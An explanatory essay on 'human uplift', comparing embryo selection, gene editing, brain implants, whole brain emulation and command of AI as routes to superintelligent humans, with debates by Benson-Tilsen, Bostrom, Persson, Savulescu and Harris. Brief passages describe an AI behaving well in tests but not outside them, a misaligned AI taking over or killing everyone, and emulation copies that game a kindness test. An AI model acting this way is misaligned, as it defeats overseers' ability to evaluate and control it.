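# Raising Humans to Superintelligence: Concentrated Power, Accidents and Ethics

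## What would it mean to give a human superintelligent abilities?

Human uplift is the proposal to give people superintelligent abilities, as an alternative to building artificial minds that combine such abilities with goals of their own. Suppose an engineer in her forties is the first to receive them, and within a year she can out-think every research institute in the world. She reads the literature of an unfamiliar field in a day and sees which of its open problems can be solved. She designs drugs, finds holes in banking software and forecasts parliamentary votes better than professionals do. She is otherwise the same person, with the same children, politics and quick temper. Supporters of uplift rely on this continuity because they know roughly what humans want, but not what a new kind of artificial mind would want. How much of her stays the same depends partly on how she gained her abilities.

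### Superintelligence and uplift

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds the best human performance in almost every field. This definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), does not specify what the intellect runs on or whether it is conscious, so it could be a computer program, an altered brain or some mixture. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

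Uplift means giving a human superintelligent abilities, either by changing the person's mind or by putting superintelligent AI under the person's command. Erler and Müller illustrate the difference with a calculator, which gives its owner the right answer to a long multiplication without improving her arithmetic. They reserve "enhancement" for interventions that alter how a person functions, and use "intellectual augmentation" for the wider class that also includes tools. If surgeons or programmers rebuilt the engineer's mind, she has the ability wherever she goes, but the changes may also have affected what she cares about. If she commands an outside AI, her character stays the same, but the maker can switch the system off, a thief can take it over, and it may pursue aims that differ from hers.

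Human intelligence amplification (HIA) is the more modest project of making living or future people more intelligent by any method. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of the genetic route, calls it "strong" in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) when it adds around 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. (IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.) He counts judgement, creativity and political charisma as parts of intelligence, but not kindness, agreeableness or conscientiousness. In practice the target narrows to IQ, because traits that are hard to measure are hard to raise. Even if such a programme succeeded in making people cleverer, nothing in its design would make them morally better.

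### Embryo selection and editing

In embryo selection, a couple produces several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and chooses which one to implant, without altering any genes. To guide the choice, a company reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, a weighted sum of many small genetic differences associated with higher test results. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by the co-founder of a gene-editing company, puts the expected gain over the parents' average at about 2 IQ points with two embryos, 6 with ten and 11.5 with two hundred. Each additional embryo adds less because the best of a random batch improves slowly as the batch grows. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is only about 2.5 above it.

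Parents can already buy such scores. In September 2026 the American startup Nucleus Genomics presented new prediction models. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company projects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring of ten embryos. By the company's method, parents who choose the top embryo gain about 7.2 points, because without the test they would on average have had an average embryo. This figure is a calculation, which Nucleus checked against genetic data on some 40,000 siblings in a British database, but nobody has followed up children whose parents selected them this way.

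The same month, the National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) had already concluded that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical practice, even when the aim is to avoid disease. Its ethics committee had also said, in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), that selecting for nonmedical traits falls outside reproductive medicine.

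Editing could in principle raise IQ far more than embryo selection, because it introduces the wanted variants directly, while selection depends on chance to combine them in one embryo. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates a gain of 50 points from 500 edits, against 12 from choosing among 500 embryos. Benson-Tilsen (2024) reaches the same 50-point figure in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. A polygenic score that explains a share r² of the variation in IQ correlates with IQ at r, so raising the score by k standard deviations should raise IQ by about r × k standard deviations. Existing scores explain more than 12% of the variation, so r is at least a third, and raising the score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Both estimates assume that effects measured across a population still add up when one person carries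 hundreds of the variants at once, which no one has observed in a human.

Laboratories are far from being able to make 500 edits. In September 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University published experiments in *Nature* on base editing, a technique that swaps single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. The method suits embryos because, as IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) explains, they repair single-strand damage well but double-strand breaks badly. The team worked on three genes, one linked to cholesterol and two to haemoglobin. Zimmer (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that in some experiments the team made both cholesterol and haemoglobin edits in the same embryo. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), every cell carried the intended edit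 in some experiments, but in others the editor also changed DNA at unintended sites, left different cells of one embryo with different genomes, or caused large deletions. Egli concluded that clinics cannot yet use the method safely.

*How to Make Superbabies* estimates that there is time for perhaps five edits in an embryo's first day. Advocates therefore want to edit stem cells in a dish, check the result, edit again, and turn a finished cell into an embryo. The cell would need the right epigenomic state, the chemical marking that controls which genes it uses as it develops. Benson-Tilsen considers this unsolved problem the main bottleneck. A baby born from such a cell in 2030 would begin a research career around 2055. Editing the brain cells of living adults would avoid the wait, but many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood, and many cells would never receive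 the edits. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adults is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

### Brain implants

A brain implant connects neurons to a computer. Electrodes pick up electrical signals, and software translates them into commands. Some experimental devices also stimulate the brain. The best-known developer is Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reported in November that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed the company to start its first pivotal trial, the stage that can support a later application to sell the device. More than 30 people had received the implant by then. The implant lets people with paralysis type or move a cursor by thought, which restores an ability most people have with their hands but doesn't change how well they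 reason.

An implant would need far more connections to improve reasoning. Benson-Tilsen puts present devices below 10,000 and the number needed for a major effect above a million, and adds that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. More electrodes would not be enough, because nobody knows how to write a program whose output a brain could use for hard thinking. Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in connecting distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, and letting the neurons sort out the signals themselves. This idea has some anatomical support, since long-distance wiring fills about half of the human brain and a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between areas matters for intelligence. No one has a credible estimate of the gain in IQ points. Musk has spoken of achieving "superhuman intelligence" through brain implants, though Erler and Müller remark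 that the details are much less clear than the ambition.

### Strong amplification falls short of superintelligence

Gaining fifty IQ points would transform a person's prospects but still leave them far less capable than the engineer in the opening example. It would raise someone with an average score to 150, a level that about one person in 2,300 reaches if scores follow a bell curve. By that estimate, about three and a half million people alive today are already at that level, and none of them can out-think a research institute.

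Benson-Tilsen aims higher, at many people seven standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 205. He estimates that this would occur naturally in about one in a trillion births, and fewer than a trillion humans have ever lived. He wants such people to work out how humanity can get through the creation of AI. He advises against going beyond seven standard deviations because the risks of altering human development grow with the size of the change. These people would still think at the speed of neurons, sleep at night and be in one place at a time.

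*How to Make Superbabies* argues that genetic methods could go past the human range, and offers the broiler chicken as evidence. Breeders have made it about 40 standard deviations heavier than its wild ancestor, mostly by combining existing genetic variants in one bird. But they had many generations to weed out failures, and the birds are not especially healthy. The essay recommends keeping the first generation of edited humans close to natural variation.

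Evolution gives another reason for caution. Benson-Tilsen discusses Algernon's law, which says that if a simple change to the brain raised intelligence without a downside, natural selection would probably have produced it already. The law has exceptions, since people with reliable food can sustain a brain that uses more energy than their ancestors could, and engineers can build with metal and electric power, which were never available to evolution.

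### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation is the only way of changing the mind that could plausibly lead to superintelligence. Scientists would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to run a working software model of it, called an emulation, with the person's memories and habits of thought. A skull would no longer limit the mind's size, and the emulation's owner could copy it, run it faster or edit it. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and a thousand copies could divide a research programme among them.

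Brain emulation is also the least developed approach. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the work into recording neural activity, mapping the wiring and building the computational model. Of the three, mapping has progressed furthest, in insects. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, made by Google, the HHMI Janelia research campus and their partners. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). A human brain has about 86 billion, half a million times as many.

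Mapping a brain is still some way from reproducing a mind, even a fly's. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. The model's main limitation, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains, is that it has no rules for how connections change with experience, so the fly cannot form a memory. In popular demonstrations that followed the September map, fly brains appeared to play video games. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) examined these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement, and one had learned a single music track and failed on others.

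The missing memory fits a more general gap that Benson-Tilsen describes. Neuroscientists understand some of what happens in a neuron within a second but very little about the processes that take longer than five, and thinking depends on those slower processes. Modellers would have to fill such gaps with whatever seemed to work, so he rates the danger of value drift much higher for emulation than for the other routes. Value drift is a change in what a person cares about that they would not have endorsed beforehand. Nobody can credibly predict when a human emulation will exist.

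### Command of AI

The remaining route is to have AI systems do the thinking, without changing the person's brain. The person sets the aims, asks the questions and decides what to do with the answers. She can do as much as the AI can, minus what she loses by asking for the wrong thing or misjudging a result. That loss may grow as the systems improve, since a person who cannot follow an argument has to take its conclusion on trust.

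When Erler and Müller surveyed AI advisors, their examples were voice assistants such as Siri, software that helps doctors make diagnoses, and automated financial planners. They thought full superintelligence was unlikely in the near term. Those examples quickly became outdated, and by late 2026 general-purpose models carry out long programming and research tasks when instructed. The leading companies also have stronger models that the public cannot use. These systems outperform the best humans in some fields but do worse in others, so no one yet controls a superintelligence in the full sense.

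Biology moves far more slowly than AI. Egli's laboratory first tried CRISPR, the older cutting technique, on human embryos about ten years ago, and it can now make base edits in three genes, though these are still unsafe for patients. Over roughly the same period, AI went from AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi but could do nothing else, to systems that take on most kinds of office and laboratory reasoning. A company can train a new model in months and release it to customers the day it is ready, whereas an implant needs years of trials and a genetically edited child needs two decades to grow up. Unless governments stop AI development, the first person with anything like superintelligent abilities will almost certainly be someone with an ordinary brain who uses an extremely capable AI. AI might then speed up the biology, in which case that person, or whoever controls the AI, would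 have a large say in who receives the other kinds of uplift.

### Alignment and three ways to fail

Alignment is the match between what a powerful agent pursues and what the people affected by it want or ought to want. Researchers mostly apply the word to AI, but the definition also fits people. Someone who commands an AI needs it to pursue her aims, and everyone else needs her aims to be tolerable. An AI that perfectly obeys a tyrant meets only the first need. Enhancing the person's own mind instead removes the doubt about whether a machine will pursue her aims, but raises a doubt about whether she will still have those aims afterward.

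Uplift could lead to a deliberate seizure of power, even if the technology has no fault. The engineer might decide that she, her company or her country should rule, and nobody would be able to stop her. Uplift could also go wrong by accident, even if she means well. She might release an organism to clean up a polluted sea, or reorganise a financial system, and misjudge an effect that no one else could check. The slowest failure is a gradual change in the engineer herself. Over some years, the enhancement, or the experience of being so much abler than everyone around her, could change what she cares about without her ever noticing a step she would have refused.

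These failures need different remedies. Rivals of equal strength could restrain someone who tried to seize power, but giving more people such abilities also creates more chances for an honest mistake. Trials and delays guard against accidents but do little to stop someone who intends harm. Guarding against gradual changes in a person's values requires an outside record of what she valued at the start and someone with the authority to hold her to it. The failures can also occur together, since a person whose values have shifted may then seize power while sincerely believing that she is carrying out her original plan.

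### History of the proposal

The idea of amplifying intelligence is about as old as AI research. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, published "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" in 1956. An online reading list, *Intelligence augmentation* (1994), lists it with early schooling, genetic tampering and drugs, which its compiler says "don't seem to work (yet)". The link with AI risk came later. By 2013 contributors to LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of that risk took place, were debating whether AI or enhanced humans should come first. Some suspected that only people well beyond the present range of human intelligence could build a safe AI. Others doubted that IQ was what researchers lacked, or feared that cleverer people would build dangerous AI sooner. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of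 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI and suggests making humans more intelligent as a way forward. Benson-Tilsen, who also expects amplification to lower the risk, gave his reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) and two months later published a long list of ways it might raise the risk.

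## Why do some people expect enhanced humans to be safer than artificial minds?

Anyone who builds an artificial mind has to give it goals, and nobody yet knows how to specify what humans want precisely enough for a superintelligence to act on. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, illustrates the problem with the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids robots to harm people or let them come to harm. A superintelligent robot that took the law literally might put everyone into an induced coma to keep them safe. Its programmers could add an exception for comas, but they would have to foresee every other perverse reading too. A nurse with the same instruction would never consider the coma, because she knows what people want to be kept safe for. Supporters of uplift hope that she could keep this understanding while gaining the robot's abilities.

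### Starting from acceptable motives

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this approach "augmentation" and lists it among four ways to choose the motives of a very powerful mind. Programmers could instead write the goals themselves, as Asimov's engineers did. They could limit the mind's interests to a small domain, such as answering questions correctly, or give it a procedure for working out what humans would want after long reflection. Augmentation starts with a creature whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent, so nobody has to design its motives.

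*Superintelligence 14*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, gives brain emulations as the example, since they would probably have human desires, at least at first. It also compares human values to a phone number, which is useless if one digit is wrong. People disagree about how fragile values are, but the more fragile they are, the more sense it makes to start with a mind that already has them.

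Danaher thinks augmentation has many shortcomings as a method. The result might depend heavily on whether the person augmented is more like Florence Nightingale or Hitler, and repeated upgrades could magnify smaller flaws in anyone. The process might also corrupt a good person, or she might reason her way to the view that humanity ought to die out. Augmentation also can't be used if engineers create superintelligence by programming it. A person who commands a superintelligent AI has human motives, but somebody still has to choose the AI's motives by one of the other methods.

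Benson-Tilsen, who is more optimistic about human starting points, argued in a 2025 forum debate that genetically enhanced children would still have fear, love, empathy and guilt, and would be open to working out shared values with the people around them. He thought a kind upbringing and light genetic selection for kindness and wisdom would be enough for most of them. He also pointed to limits that an AI lacks. A child's skull has a fixed size, no one can run experiments on a software copy of her, and she depends on years of care and teaching. An AI might improve itself repeatedly without outside help, whereas a person with an IQ of 195 would still have one brain and would need other people's cooperation to do anything large.

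A commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 post in which Benson-Tilsen asks the effective altruism movement to support this work, added that enhanced humans would certainly be conscious. If an AI without consciousness replaced humanity, nobody would be left to experience anything.

### Benson-Tilsen's case for more intelligence

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen considers whether amplification would raise or lower the existential risk from AI, that is, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. His shortest argument has three steps:

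1. Making many people less intelligent would not lower the risk.
2. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one for keeping the risk low.
3. So raising intelligence would probably lower the risk.

He admits this is not really a proof. It applies the reversal test, a challenge to people who think raising a trait would do harm. If they think lowering it would also do harm, they must explain why the present level happens to be the best one.

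Another argument is that good outcomes are rare and take more understanding than bad ones. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects extra intelligence to help mainly with the good ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon must know where to cut and what to do afterwards for the patient to heal. Similarly, it is easier to make nuclear material melt down than to draw usable power from it. Benson-Tilsen adds that some of the most important constructive tasks allow only one attempt. People trying to build any kind of powerful AI can learn from many failures, but those who want a safe one may not survive their first mistake, so they have to find the answer by thinking. He also expects large numbers of geniuses to provide many of the cures and inventions that people now hope to get from AI, which would weaken the motive for taking risks with it.

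His remaining argument is that wide access to an empowering technology is safer than narrow access. Societies usually rely on a moral majority that can outmatch the few who break its rules. If only a few people have the technology, rule-breakers may capture it, or its users may start to break the rules. With wide access, the majority also becomes better at keeping order. This argument does not apply to the engineer in the opening example, since she is the only person with her abilities.

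A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubted that intelligence is what humanity lacks, because millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the danger from AI. The commenter suggested that good strategic judgement may depend only weakly on intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking this through, but that it made other traits more worth influencing too, for instance through good parenting. He generally answers such objections by saying that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, which more brainpower would help people perform.

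### The limits of the reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a test to expose status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things are. It cites a study that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of customers with reliable service preferred to keep it, and 58% of those with cheaper, less reliable service preferred to keep theirs. Fewer than 6% of each group wanted the other group's service. Bostrom and Ord suspect that many opponents of enhancement have the same bias toward the present level of human intelligence.

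The test has a simple mathematical basis. If *g(x)* is how well society does when average intelligence is *x*, then someone who thinks that a small rise and a small fall in intelligence would both do harm must believe that *g* has a local peak at today's value of *x*. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so this belief needs a reason. Such reasons sometimes exist, as Bostrom and Ord accept. Human hearts are probably about the right size for human bodies, because natural selection removed the ones that weren't. But Bostrom and Ord doubt that intelligence is similar, since modern life requires much more abstract reasoning than life on the savanna did.

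In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen himself gives a better reason why the present level of intelligence might be near a peak, at least until institutions catch up. Society's controls on dangerous technologies, however good they are, developed to suit people of roughly present intelligence. Tax inspectors and safety regulators, for instance, can usually follow what the people they supervise are doing. If intelligence rose quickly, these controls might fail before anyone could rebuild them.

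Bostrom and Ord argue that a society bears the transition costs of enhancement once but keeps the benefits permanently. This argument is persuasive for their examples, such as rewriting school curricula and tax codes. It is much weaker if the transition might end in catastrophe, because a society that does not survive never gets the benefits.

Bostrom and Ord also present a second version of the test as a story. A chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and scientists offset it with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone smarter than before. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. They conclude that the therapy would have been a good idea even if there had never been any poison. However, the gain in the story is modest, gradual and shared by the whole population,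 whereas the engineer's abilities rise far beyond the human range within a year and nobody else's do.

Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. Clarke (2016) argues that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. The test gives a fair reason to welcome a few extra IQ points for everyone, but very little reason to expect superintelligence to be safe.

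### Persson and Savulescu against Harris

The premise that harm is easier than help can also support the opposite conclusion. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu used it to argue that raising intelligence is dangerous unless people also become more moral. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they defend the premise with the example of a car. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get a chance to save as many. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed and stays up only if nearly all of them are looked after.

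Persson and Savulescu also argue that scientific progress, which cleverer people would speed up, puts the means of mass killing within reach of small groups and eventually of individuals. Even if hardly anyone wants to use them, a large population will contain someone who does. Suppose that a million people could each release a lethal virus, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With five million such people, it is over 99%. Persson and Savulescu therefore want researchers to look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside traditional moral education.

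The bioethicist John Harris rejected nearly every step of this argument. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he gives the example of a 2009 flight to Detroit on which a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb and probably saved 290 people in a few moments. He adds that vaccination is also quick, and that eradicating smallpox saved lives on the same scale as the disease had taken them. Persson and Savulescu reply that people can make such rescues only when they happen to be near a threat they can stop, and that the World Health Organization's smallpox programme took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas terrorists who released the virus in major airports could start a global epidemic far sooner. They seem to be right on this point, at least for individuals acting alone.

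Harris's other objections don't depend on it. He points out that better morals don't prevent asteroid strikes or new diseases, and won't stop a well-meaning person from making a disastrous mistake. He also argues that every delay in cognitive enhancement means the loss of lives that faster research would have saved. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, had also read Persson and Savulescu as implying that scientists should slow down. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that a delay would hold back moral enhancement too.

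Persson and Savulescu deny that they want such a delay. They had called scientific progress worse "in one respect", because it makes weapons more available, but they agree that moral enhancement depends on further research. They would like to pursue moral and cognitive enhancement at the same time. A commenter on *New cause area* suggested offering a free cognitive upgrade to people who also accept a moral one, although somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement.

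Much of the remaining dispute is over whether intelligence makes people morally better. Harris thinks it often does. Racists, for example, usually hold false beliefs about other groups, and education has helped reduce racism over the past century. Persson and Savulescu answer that people who know racism is wrong can still feel hostile to strangers, and that knowing what is right doesn't supply the motivation to do it. Carter and Gordon (2015), in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, question whether cognitive and moral enhancement can be separated at all, since they consider certain moral goods essential to thinking well.

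Harris also fears that a biological treatment for immorality would take away the freedom to do wrong, and that doing right would then lose its value. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that effective treatment would rely on people's moral reasoning, and that preventing atrocities justifies some loss of freedom.

Benson-Tilsen shares a premise with Persson and Savulescu but reaches a different conclusion, partly because they have different actors in mind. Suppose that preventing a catastrophe takes more ability than causing one. Humanity as a whole can already cause one, since it has nuclear weapons and laboratories that can alter viruses. Extra intelligence would add little to what it can destroy, but might give it the ideas it needs to protect itself, which is Benson-Tilsen's view. Most individuals cannot yet cause a catastrophe, so extra intelligence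 would give them the means of destruction before the means of prevention, as Persson and Savulescu fear.

The balance depends on whether defenders can act before an attack succeeds. Cleverer scientists might design a vaccine against an engineered virus, but they would also have to make and distribute it while the virus was spreading. If defence is usually that slow, Persson and Savulescu have the better argument, unless greater intelligence also makes people much less inclined to attack. If only one person were superintelligent, there would not be many potential attackers to worry about, but nobody of equal ability could defend against her, and almost everything would depend on her motives and judgement.

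### How many people already have acceptable values?

Critics in the 2025 debate sharply challenged Benson-Tilsen's confidence in human motives. He had guessed, admitting that the number was rough, that 99% of people are either beneficent or "neutral", meaning that they do no active harm even when they have the choice. His critics cited the world wars and genocides of the twentieth century. One guessed that the figure was no more than 90%, because of the number of psychopaths and narcissists, and another guessed that at least 20% of Americans would support efforts to harm him or people he cared about.

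A more damaging reply is that most people do seem decent, but their good behaviour may owe a lot to their circumstances, since most have never had great power with little accountability. AI researchers likewise do not trust an AI just because it behaves well while it is confined and can do little harm. Psychologists and historians have studied what power does to people, and without that evidence the 99% figure is weak evidence of how someone would act after uplift.

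Benson-Tilsen replied that his critics were comparing very different dangers. He agreed that conflict between large groups is a serious worry, but he thinks a few exceptionally clever children with ordinary human failings could not kill everyone by themselves, while a misaligned superintelligent AI could. One critic objected that such children might find one another and work together, and that their intelligence would then multiply the ordinary harm people do to each other. Another conceded that a misaligned human threatens fewer people than a misaligned AI, but added that human values will matter much more once someone has an AI that reliably obeys.

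Benson-Tilsen has the stronger argument in this exchange for people with IQs of about 195. But his reassurance comes partly from their physical limits, which disappear at higher levels of uplift. An emulation has no skull and its owner can copy it, and a person who commands a superintelligent AI may not need anyone else's cooperation. Even if 99% of people have acceptable values, this is more reassuring when someone picks the recipient at random than when people compete for the position, because those who most want power may well be more dangerous than average.

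### Twenty years to grow up

Genetic enhancement may come too late, since an enhanced child would need two decades or more to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area* argued that it would be better to work directly on aligning AI and later use that AI to develop enhancement. Benson-Tilsen concedes in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* that the genetic route is almost useless if an AI capable of taking over the world arrives within 15 years. He wants governments to halt AI development, but a halt only gives people more time, which he thinks they should use to produce minds that can find a lasting solution.

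He also calculates what the genetic route is worth if no halt happens. Suppose such an AI, if it hasn't yet arrived, has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is then 0.95^*t*. If enhanced people would have made the world safe in 50 years and extra funding brings this forward to 40, the funding helps only if the AI would have arrived between those dates. The probability of that is 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5%. With an annual chance of 10%, it is about 1%, which he still considers very valuable because everyone's life is at stake.

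The result depends heavily on the annual chance. If that chance is 20%, the same calculation gives about 0.01%. The calculation also assumes that enhanced people would succeed at all.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that researchers could develop a method any sooner. Geneticists can learn from the natural variation among billions of living people, while an experiment on an adult brain gives one data point after perhaps a year. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility that lets a child's brain adjust to changes. He says he would probably join an adult programme if it had funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

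### Inspecting and correcting an enhanced person

An enhanced human may also be harder to examine and correct than an AI. A commenter on *Superintelligence 14* argued that engineers could trace the values of an AI they had designed and tested for years, but not those of an emulation. Developers can run the same AI through thousands of trial situations, retrain it when it misbehaves and delete the versions that fail, but it would be unethical to treat a person that way. Critics of enhancement have therefore asked why anyone who could guarantee an enhanced human's values could not more easily guarantee an AI's.

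Benson-Tilsen concedes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that very intelligent people would be outside the range society is used to. Others would find it harder to understand what they were doing, or to notice when they were lying or overconfident. Parents and teachers might be less successful at passing values on to them, and the authorities might struggle to punish them.

He gives only a partial answer, which is that humans can be corrected by other humans. Genetically enhanced children take a long time to grow up, which is a disadvantage in a race with AI, but it gives parents and teachers two decades to watch and influence them before they have any power. Engineers can inspect an AI's workings, but this only helps if they can interpret what they find, and an AI that behaves well in a test may not do so outside it.

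Neither advantage fully applies to the routes that could lead to superintelligence. An emulation's owner could test and reset it like a program, but it may be a person, and its abilities might grow too fast for anyone to supervise. A person who commands an AI has had an ordinary upbringing, and other people can judge her character in the usual ways, but both she and they may be unable to check the plans her AI gives her.

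## Would a person's values survive the enhancement?

Enhancement could change what the engineer cares about in two ways. The procedure might alter the parts of her brain that produce her motives, as some drugs and injuries do. Or it might leave those parts intact but put her in situations nothing in her life had prepared her for. More careful surgeons or programmers could reduce the first risk, but the second would remain even after a flawless operation. The second risk also applies to someone with an ordinary brain who commands a superintelligent AI.

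### Improving an emulation by trial and selection

The procedure is most dangerous for an emulation, because people could edit it freely long before they understood it. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a programmer's term for software so tangled that nobody can safely change one part of it. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, and Salamon points out that people could do the same with an emulation and then copy any version that worked. If the engineer became an emulation, its owner might proceed like this:

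1. Make a hundred copies of the emulation.
2. Change each copy slightly and at random, for instance by strengthening some connections or adding neurons to one region.
3. Give every copy the same hard problems and score the answers.
4. Keep the copy with the best score, discard the others and start again from the winner.

The score doesn't measure kindness, honesty or restraint, so if a change makes a copy slightly better at the problems and slightly more callous, that copy wins. For example, a copy might concentrate better if it felt nothing when the owner discarded the others, or finish sooner if it never stopped to ask whether a problem ought to be solved.

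A simple model shows how quickly this could add up. Suppose the random changes in each round make some copies kinder and others less kind, with a standard deviation of one unit. The best of a hundred copies is about 2.5 standard deviations above average at problem-solving. If the effects on problem-solving and kindness correlate at *r*, the winner's kindness shifts by about 2.5 × *r* units per round. A correlation of −0.1 therefore lowers kindness by a quarter of a unit per round, or ten units after forty rounds. If the correlation is zero, there is no consistent drift, but the winner's kindness still moves by about one unit at random in each round. Random steps accumulate with the square root of their number, so after forty rounds the emulation would typically be about six units from where it started. Kindness would probably fall, because a random change to a complicated mechanism is more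 likely to damage it than to improve it, and the owner removes only the damage that lowers the score.

The owner could add a test of kindness to the score. That would remove copies that had become openly cruel, but favour any that could work out what the examiners wanted to see.

Another precaution is to leave long intervals between rounds, so that each improved version can study how to make the next change without altering its values. The owner could also stop once the emulation was moderately cleverer than any human and ask it to design a safe AI instead. Both plans depend on everyone with the technology being equally patient, and on the improved version still wanting to protect the original values even though its own have already drifted somewhat.

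The first volunteers may be a poor starting point too, because the project depends on caution and they would be unusually incautious. Early scanning methods will probably destroy the brain, which would attract people who like risk. Volunteers for this kind of improvement would also have to accept that many damaged copies of them would be created.

An emulation's values could be wrong even before anyone tried to improve it. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* says that the regions beneath the cortex matter most for values but are more varied in structure than the cortex and would take much more work to model accurately. A team in a hurry might therefore produce an emulation that reasons well before it can produce one with normal feelings. Even if the original emulation were faithful, Salamon warns, edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Competition could have the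 same effect as the owner's score, because employers who could buy an emulation's job skills without the rest of its personality might have little reason to pay for the rest.

Genetic enhancement leaves more of a person's ordinary nature in place, and researchers could identify and avoid genetic variants that are more common in people with antisocial personalities. However, *HIA and X-risk part 2* acknowledges that a method of raising intelligence might directly affect people's interests or values. A participant in an online discussion of these methods described experiments in which scientists made the neural stem cells of mice divide more often. The mice grew bigger but badly organised brains, and were unusually aggressive and antisocial. This supports the advice to keep edited humans close to natural variation.

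### Parkinson's drugs and impulse control

Doctors already have evidence that treating one brain function can change what a person wants. Dopamine agonists imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger that people with Parkinson's disease lack. The drugs improve movement, but *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) explains that they also act on the brain's reward pathways. Some patients develop an impulse control disorder, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or sexual behaviour.

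*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) assessed 470 patients in Luxembourg with one question from a standard rating scale. It found signs of a disorder in 15.4% of the 253 who took an agonist and 6.9% of the 217 who did not. It also followed 156 patients for two years, during which the problem became more common among agonist users. Doctors had decided who received the drugs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but sex and other medicines did not affect the result and age at diagnosis affected it very little.

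A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found these disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. The risk rose with the dose, which strengthens the case that the drugs are responsible. Patients who had a disorder were also more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they became ill. However, Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, studied outpatients with no previously known disorder and concluded that impulsivity makes these disorders more severe but does not cause them. If they are right, choosing calm and self-controlled people for enhancement would limit the damage but would not prevent it.

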